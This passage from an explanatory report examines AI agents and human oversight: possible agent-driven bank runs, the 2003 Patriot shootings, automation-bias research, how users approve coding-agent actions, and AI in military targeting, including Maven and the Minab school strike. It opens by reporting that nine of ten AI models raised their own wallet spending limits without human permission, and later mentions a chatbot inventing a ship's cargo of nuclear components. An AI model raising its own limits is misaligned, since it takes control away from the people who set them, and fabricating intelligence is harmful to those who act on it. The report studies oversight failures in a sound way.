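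Spending limits reduce the amount in dispute, as long as the agent cannot change them. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on wallets from the cryptocurrency company Circle without human permission. He doesn't describe the test, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

### Barr's argument about bank runs

Barr's larger worry was that agents acting correctly for many customers could drain a bank's deposits. In a period of stress, he said, they could detect differences in interest rates or signals about a bank's stability and move money by themselves, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes". Managers and regulators would then have no time to respond.

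The full argument has four premises:

1. Agents watch interest rates and news continuously.
2. Moving money costs almost nothing.
3. Many agents rely on similar models.
4. Banks fund long loans with deposits that can leave at once.

The assumption that agents can watch continuously is the easiest to accept, at least for interest rates, which a program can check every minute. A bank's health is harder to watch because banks don't publish their deposits hour by hour. An agent would have to rely on share prices, news reports and social media, any of which can be wrong.

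An agent mainly saves customers attention, since bank transfers are already free or cheap in many countries. Someone with £10,000 in savings would gain £20 a year from an account that pays 0.2 percentage points more, and many people wouldn't spend an evening filling in forms for that. An agent would do it for every customer who asked, and again the following month. Barr alluded to this when he contrasted agents with customers who once had to make transfers themselves.

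The premise about similar models needs the most care, because Barr's speech applied it to traders. He said they might react alike because they use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The point reasonably extends to depositors, who may be even more likely to act alike because their decision is simpler. They mostly choose whether to stay or leave, while a trader can choose among thousands of assets and order sizes. Agents might act alike even without similar models, since five quite different programs that each rank banks by interest rate will pick the same bank.

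The last premise is true of ordinary banking, even without AI. A bank can lend for 25 years out of money that customers may withdraw today because, on a normal day, few of them do. Technology other than agents is making some of that money easier to move. Tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded on a shared digital ledger, let companies move cash outside banking hours, while banks still rely on the same money to fund their business (PYMNTS, *Kansas City Fed Flags Funding Challenges From Tokenized Deposits*, 2026).

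If all four premises hold, a large outflow could happen very quickly. Whether the bank then fails also depends on how much cash it has and how fast it can borrow. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), 87% of contacts in the Federal Reserve's latest survey named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. They pointed mainly to cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a possible fall in share prices, rather than to rapid outflows.

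### The speed of Silicon Valley Bank's failure

Human depositors have already come close to the speed that Barr described. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a bond sale and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. Together the two sums came to about 85% of its deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, which Barr led. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

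People, not AI agents, made these withdrawals, using phones and computers, after hearing the news from colleagues and investors. The customers were unusually alike. Many were start-ups that took advice from the same venture capital firms, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so their owners had good reason to withdraw them quickly.

This both weakens and supports Barr's argument. It shows that a bank can lose most of its deposits in two days without any agents, so agents would make less difference at a bank whose customers are already alert and frightened. They could matter more at a bank that serves households, which relies on thousands of people who hold small balances and rarely think about them. An agent would watch each person's balance about as closely as a company treasurer watches the company's cash.

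### A hypothetical bank

Suppose a bank has 100 of deposits and 8 of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. It holds 20 in liquid assets, such as cash and government bonds that it can sell immediately, and 88 in loans. AI agents manage 30% of the deposits, and the same signal prompts them all to withdraw. The table compares an immediate withdrawal with one spread evenly over ten days. The discounts on the loans are assumptions that reflect the worse price a hurried seller gets.

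| | All 30 leave at once | 3 leave each day for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| When liquid assets run out | Within minutes | On day 7 |
| Extra cash the bank needs | 10 | 10 |
| Assumed discount on loans it sells | 20% | 5% |
| Loans it must sell to raise 10 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| Loss on the sale | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Capital left | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The bank needs the same 10 in both cases, and on paper it survives both. But the immediate exit is much more dangerous than the difference in losses suggests, because nobody can sell a loan portfolio in minutes. The bank would have to stop paying out deposits unless it could borrow from the central bank at once, which requires preparation. In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency facility. With ten days, even an unprepared bank has six full days to find a lender or a buyer, or to offer higher interest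 rates to customers who might stay.

The customers who hold the other 70 of deposits could change the result in either direction. If the bank stops paying, they will want their money too, and even a solvent bank could not pay them all at once. A slower outflow avoids a halt in payments but gives these customers more time to hear about the trouble and withdraw their money.

### Why a run might be slower or smaller

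Experts who spoke to Crosman (2026) for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* thought it unlikely that Meta's Muse or any other agent would soon sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks, because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. The technical hurdles are real, but inertia is a weaker defence in the long run because overcoming it is one of the main reasons to use an agent. Inertia will slow adoption but offer little protection once a customer has signed up.

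Deposit insurance is a better defence. In the US it covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so a sensible agent with a smaller balance has little reason to react to a rumour. If 20 of the 30 in the example were insured and stayed, the bank could pay the other 10 out of its liquid assets. However, insurance only removes the fear of loss, so agents would still have a reason to move money to another insured bank that pays more. Insurance might even prompt some withdrawals, since an agent managing $1 million could split it among four banks to get full cover, which would take $750,000 out of the first bank even with no sign of trouble. After that the customer would have less reason to run.

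Transfer limits can slow withdrawals, but only for large balances. With a daily limit of £20,000, a customer with £200,000 needs ten days to move it all, while a customer with £5,000 can do so immediately. Banks could also block third-party agents, but they would have to recognise them first, which Barr said they could not reliably do. Introducing a block during a panic would also alarm the customers the bank was trying to keep. A block imposed from the start is safer, though it denies customers a service they may want.

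Barr's proposals included strict authentication, technical limits on what agents can do, and explicit consent for specific actions. Explicit consent would probably do the most to slow a run, because customers would have to approve each large transfer on their phones before the money could leave. Asking for consent every time would take away much of the benefit of having an agent, so banks would need to require it only for transfers above some amount.

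Customers will also give their agents different instructions. One might ask for the highest rate, another might want everything at a single bank, and a third might tell the agent never to move the emergency fund. The hypothetical bank runs out of liquid assets only if more than two thirds of the agent-run money leaves at the same moment, and varied instructions could easily keep the share below that. They will help less if most people keep the default settings, because a few AI companies will then in effect have written the instructions for everyone.

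Agents might also react less hastily than people. A well-designed agent could check a rumour against official statements and the insurance limit before acting. The fund-withdrawal experiment described earlier gives mixed support for this, since only the Q-learning agents withdrew far too often. But withdrawing can be the rational choice. An uninsured depositor who expects others to run does better by withdrawing first, and a more capable agent may recognise this sooner.

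How much this matters depends on how many people give agents control of their money. In the survey for Mills, 20% of UK adults said they would definitely or probably use AI that acts autonomously on preset goals, compared with 30% for AI that asks permission each time. Only 13% were willing to give AI tools real-time access to their financial information, which an agent would need to manage a bank account. The 20% and 13% figures are hard to reconcile, and the lower one is probably the better guide for now. If wealthier customers adopt agents first, however, 13% of adults could hold much more than 13% of deposits. The 30% in the hypothetical is therefore possible in the future, but it is well above what the survey supports for today.

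### System-wide harm without a run

Mills is also concerned with a slower process. If enough consumers delegate their finances to agents that each do their best for one customer, money could move continuously between firms. The review says this could, in theory, change prices and products in markets such as savings and insurance. Much of that would be welcome, since British savers have £300 billion in low-interest accounts and would earn another £3 billion a year for every extra percentage point of interest. But the money would come mostly from banks, which rely on those idle balances as cheap and stable funding. Banks are also less exposed to runs when savers are slow to move their money.

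Mills expects AI risk to shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system, because automation spreads problems quickly between firms and complexity hides them while they build up. A regulator who examines one firm at a time would miss this, as the bond funds' supervisors did. Mills therefore recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to look for patterns across firms, and that it work towards a trusted protocol for identifying agents and their permissions. The FCA's board and executive will decide whether to adopt these recommendations.

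A common protocol would settle many disputes like the one over the train ticket, because it would show which agent acted and under what permission. It would also remove some of the technical hurdles that make a run by agents unlikely. Banks can prepare for a run by holding more liquid assets, but this leaves them less to lend. To cover the whole 30 immediately, the hypothetical bank would have to raise its liquid assets from 20 to 30 and cut its lending from 88 to 78. That would leave about 11% less for mortgages and business loans every year, even if a run never happened.

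## The Patriot missile shootings of 2003 and research on human supervisors

Barr's proposal that customers approve specific transfers would help only if they examined what they approved. Armed forces have long relied on people to supervise fast machines. That supervision failed twice in under two weeks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army crews operating Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

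Patriot was rule-based automation, not agentic AI. Its software classified objects by their speed, path, altitude and response to an electronic identity check, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. It couldn't plan or choose among tools. But its crews had much the same job as an AI agent's supervisor, because they had to decide quickly whether to trust a machine's data on events they couldn't see for themselves.

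### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space in the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He notes that Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and ambiguous and mistaken identity is much more likely. The borrowed mode was also close to all-or-nothing, and operators could influence its decisions at only a few points.

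When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched it on. Hawley reports that the Army left that war so confident in Patriot that it later reduced crews' training and experience. Yet during the war, a timing error in the software had made one battery miss a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. Specialists had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it.

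### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator.

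The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted the rules.

An identity check should have caught the mistake. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded signal to an aircraft, which replies automatically. Coalition aircraft could reply to an encrypted signal or a simpler unencrypted one. The Tornado didn't answer the encrypted signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery couldn't send the unencrypted signal because it didn't have the codes loaded.

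The codes may have been missing because of poor communications. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was operating without its crew. The inquiry concluded that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

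Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, since the software was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

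### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt. Commanders then wanted a second look before each launch, so some units left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. According to Hawley, this improvised safeguard led directly to the second shooting.

On 2 April, radar interference near Karbala, in central Iraq, produced a false ballistic missile track on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, apparently to prepare for a decision. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier. The officer either didn't know what the order would do or forgot under pressure.

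Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary didn't explain how anyone had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

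The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. The rest is easier to reconcile, because *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks ("ghost tracks"). If that happened here, the second battery's report did not confirm the missile, since its radar may have helped create the track. This would also be an unintended interaction, because the two radars could together show a nonexistent missile without either being faulty. As with the bank's reviewing agent, the second check would have added confidence without adding independent evidence.

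### How supervision weakened

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the war, more than 4,000 for each of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, even a very low error rate is dangerous. If the software misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would flag about four friendly aircraft along with the nine real missiles, so almost a third of its identifications would be wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that a largely automatic system suited to heavy missile attacks was a poor match for this war.

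The crews nevertheless had good reason to trust Patriot, which was reliable at its main job. It destroyed all nine missiles, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. But that record was almost no evidence of how the system would treat a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. A bank could make the same mistake by trusting a payment agent because it had processed thousands of genuine invoices correctly.

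Long quiet periods made it harder for operators to use the little time they had. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army laboratory's assessment, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for hours while nothing unusual happens. Automation can also give operators more to monitor, because complex systems have more parts that report their status. On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, where ten sailors died in a 2017 collision with a tanker, the crew ignored fault notifications on a crowded display. Knight Capital's staff similarly overlooked the emails about their router.

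In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why skill also suffers. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operators then get too little practice to do those tasks well. Designers may also introduce automation because it outperforms people, and then ask a person to judge whether it is performing correctly.

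Patriot crews fit this description closely. The Army's inquiry criticised their training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking, and routine transfers moved operators on before they became experts. Hawley says simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are difficult to recreate.

Even a skilled operator needs context. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) uses a standard definition of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol, but lacked the information to understand what it meant or project what would happen next. This lack of information was a general problem. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, radar planes and Navy ships didn't routinely share and match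 their data, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

Operators can still be blamed when they had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order because it believed he should have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias. Central Command later decided that no discipline was warranted, so Patriot is only a partial example.

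*Machine Failing* describes a clearer one. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The Defense Department's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed the ship's combat system. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but didn't hold the developers of its navigation software to account.

### Whether more human control would have helped

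The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. The Army later added a "Weapon Safe" setting, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system fires (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This was a better second check than keeping the launchers on standby, because making them ready no longer triggered a shot.

*Machine Failing* is more sceptical, doubting that more experienced crews would have made much difference in so little time. It blames a development process in which crews could comment only once the design was nearly fixed. Testers had already found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training. The British inquiry's finding about the Tornado suggests that better training could have made a difference in that case. A crew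 that had practised with false alarms would have had a reason to wait, and waiting would probably have prevented the shooting. In the F/A-18 case the order itself fired the missile, so a clearer design would have helped more than better judgement.

Requiring human approval can also weaken air defence. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq, however, launched no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

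### An experiment with 9,000 people

Hawley's team regarded automation bias and careless automation by designers as the two main causes of the shootings. The role of automation bias is hard to prove afterwards, because nobody can know what the same crews would have done without the machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment on a similar task with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the US, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK.

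Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which features of the aircraft were partly or fully hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training, and randomized whether its suggestion was right.

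People with some background in AI, but not a great deal, were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into a single index and estimated that the probability of switching rose from 20% at the lowest scores to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest. They interpret this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People also switched more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice.

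These percentages count switches to correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, so they are not error rates. They may also look low because the advice was right about half the time and so would have contradicted only about half of the first answers. If few people abandoned an answer that the AI supported, a switching rate of 25% means that people switched in roughly half of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

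The 16% is the least certain of the three estimates, because three quarters of responses came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that they are a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this kind of work, but Patriot crews' professional training taught them to trust the machine. The result still suggests that a brief training course that makes staff comfortable with AI, without showing them how it fails, could make them rely on it more.

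### What users of coding agents approve

Evidence from real use comes mainly from software engineering. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Newer users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

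Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, experienced users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that many were following the work.

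The figures don't prove that supervision stayed equally good. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad action by refusing it, so interruptions would rise once users stopped approving each step, even if they became no more watchful. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often despite granting the agent more freedom. Neither rate measures whether users interrupted at the right moments, which matters most.

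A later study shows that step-by-step approval can miss most dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

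An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers had less to lose than if they had been working on their own code. These limitations don't explain the sharp decline within sessions as easily, and that decline matches what Hawley says about vigilance. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

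The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans come up less often than single commands, and a person can compare a plan with what they wanted, which is the main reason fewer approvals can mean better supervision. A person may think about all four decisions when approving one plan and three risky steps, but about none when approving 200 commands. A fall in approvals could also mean that people have stopped paying attention. To tell the difference, a firm could plant harmless test errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

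### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a firm's agents propose 600 actions an hour, and a person takes 20 seconds to check each one. Each hour's proposals then take 12,000 seconds to check, which requires 3.3 reviewers working without a break. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, the agents make six errors an hour, and reviewers who catch 60% of them miss an average of 2.4.

The firm could instead use software to pick the riskiest 60 proposals and give them to one reviewer, who would have a minute for each. The table shows how the result depends on how well the software sorts and how much the extra time helps. The catch rates are assumptions.

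| Arrangement | Reviewers | Errors among the proposals checked | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that pass each hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 600 for 20 seconds | 3.3 | 6 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Check all 600 for 6 seconds | 1 | 6 | 20% | 4.8 |
| Check the riskiest 60 for a minute | 1 | 5 | 90% | 1.5 |
| The same, but extra time doesn't help | 1 | 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| The same, with poor sorting | 1 | 3 | 90% | 3.3 |

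With good sorting, one reviewer lets through fewer errors than three or four reviewers who check everything. The higher catch rate is plausible because the reviewer has three times as long for each proposal and finds an error in every 12 proposals instead of every 100, which makes it easier to stay alert. But if the software puts fewer than four of the six errors in the risky group, the firm would do better to check everything.

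The table counts all errors equally, although a wrong payment of £20 matters much less than one of £200,000. A firm should therefore sort actions by how much harm an error could do as well as by how likely it is, so that large or irreversible actions wait for a person even when the agent seems reliable.

A bank can usually hold a suspicious payment for an hour with little harm, but a Patriot crew that held fire against a real missile might have died, along with the troops it was protecting. Commanders therefore have to decide beforehand which kinds of target justify a fast response, and they face the same choice with today's targeting software.

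Sorting also moves some of the trust from the agent to the software that ranks its proposals. Patriot's crews also relied on a sorting system, and it misclassified a Tornado. A firm can test its sorting by checking some of the unreviewed proposals at random, but this finds errors slowly. If there is one error an hour among 540 unreviewed proposals, a reviewer who checks 20 of them an hour will find an error only about once every 27 hours.

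## AI in military targeting

Officers planning an air campaign choose targets from lists of hundreds of places, and software increasingly helps to write those lists. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which recommend targets or other actions and leave the formal decision to a person. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it can select and engage targets without further human action.

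### From collecting data to assessing a strike

Suppose a drone films a warehouse near an enemy port. A classifier, a program that sorts images or signals into categories, marks four objects in the video as missile launchers. A language model summarises two years of reports about the warehouse. Other software ranks the warehouse 30th among 200 possible targets and proposes a bomb small enough to spare the houses across the road. A commander approves the strike, a pilot carries it out, and a classifier compares images from before and after.

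| Step | What AI can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Classifiers pick out vehicles, buildings and signals | Where to look, and for what |
| Developing a target | Classifiers suggest what a site contains, and language models summarise reports about it | Whether it is a lawful military target |
| Ranking targets | Software scores candidates against the commander's aims | Which ones go on the list, and in what order |
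| Choosing a weapon | Software matches weapons to the target and estimates the damage | Whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable |
| Approving and attacking | Software can guide the weapon to its target | Whether to strike |
| Assessing the result | Classifiers compare images from before and after | Whether the strike worked, whom it killed and whether to repeat it |

An agent can link the first four steps without anyone starting each one. It might detect a new image, search for related reports, draft a target file and request a matching weapon. If the classifier has mistaken four water tanks for launchers, the agent will treat them as launchers in every later step, much as the bank's agents accepted the forged account number.

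Language models also introduce mistakes of their own. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions a special operations analyst who used a chatbot to assess a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components bound for Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship.

### The Maven Smart System

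The main US decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, writes in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 because analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Maven now combines drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence in one place. In a demonstration described by the television station KTVZ, Stanley showed Maven identifying possible targets and moving them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously needed eight or nine systems to do this.

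The US military used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude worked alongside Maven. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not create targets directly but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest.

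These accounts establish roughly what Maven does, but how well it works is much less clear because most of the evidence comes from officials who are promoting it. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two figures probably refer to different steps, but he defined neither, and neither shows how long a person spends checking a target.

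CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a demonstration in which an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The comparison shows a large saving of labour but doesn't measure accuracy.

In the best-known accuracy figures, from Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg published the data in 2024, so Maven has probably improved since then. The figures also cover only the recognition of objects in images, and a classifier can recognise a building without any indication of who uses it.

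### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". With Maven, staff feed in candidates and work through the results, whereas Agent Network could start the process before anyone asks a question.

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, describes Agent Network in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, provide the technology. The project's partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, but not Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign.

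The announcement is mostly a statement of intent. It includes a promise of rigorous testing but no test results or error rates. The technology news site MeriTalk lists "predictive targeting" among the uses of these human-supervised agents. That could mean predicting where a missile launcher will move next or which people will turn out to be fighters, and the second would be far more prone to error.

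The department also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is an important limit on the final step, but software that reduces thousands of findings to a few options has already made a selection, and the commander never sees the findings it left out.

The number of agents is another problem. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents. The official conceded that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

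### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of Epic Fury, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Torpey, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

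The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and later said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By 11 March, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting had told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to a US strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

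US databases had for years wrongly listed the school compound as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. There was a military base next door, but walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from it by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

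Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why. This differs slightly from ordinary automation bias, because staff seem to have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the software had checked.

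Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. Months earlier, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had also cited sources who blamed people. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People created the false record and failed to correct it, Maven passed it on, and other people assumed Maven included a check that it apparently lacked. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. If so, an automated check was feasible, but nobody had made sure one was in place before the war.

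Staff cuts may have mattered as much as software. The Defense Department's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% to fewer than 20 people, and none of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. According to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Kelly's office, Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one, and Kelly raised the cut with its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper.

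US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If comparing each target with recent images and public maps took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 staff hours, or just over three working days for a team of 20.

Bloomberg's sources said that the pace left less time for extra confirmation. That is plausible for the final days, but somebody could have checked the school at any time in the previous eight years. Speed therefore explains a mistaken strike on a building with an outdated label less well than it would explain one on a moving truck.

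Much of the evidence that would establish Maven's role is still secret. The public doesn't know what the person who approved the strike saw, how long they looked at it, why the site ranked so highly or whether a language model processed its file. Common Dreams reported that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified the target. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but in September a Pentagon spokesperson said the strike was still under investigation.

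The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran is the only official body to have published a full conclusion. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". An attacker must verify a target no matter how it was chosen, so the finding does not depend on how much Maven was to blame.

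### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza for attack. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

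One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. Officers also said that a manual check of a sample had found Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, although the military did not necessarily attack everyone on it.

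Lavender's main error was to mark people who had little or no connection to an armed group. The 20-second check confirmed that a target was male, which did not test that connection, so it could not have caught most of these mistakes even if reviewers had spent longer on it.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about what to call the system, since a database can also produce ratings. The more important dispute is over how officers used the results, and an official rule is weak evidence of what people did under pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also refers to Israel's military use of automated digital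 tools, but the figures of 20 seconds and 10% still depend on Abraham's sources.

Abraham reports that Lavender sorted data about people, while officers and other systems carried out the remaining steps. Lavender was therefore not an AI agent. Its use provides evidence about hurried human approval, but little about agents that plan or act.

### When approval is only nominal

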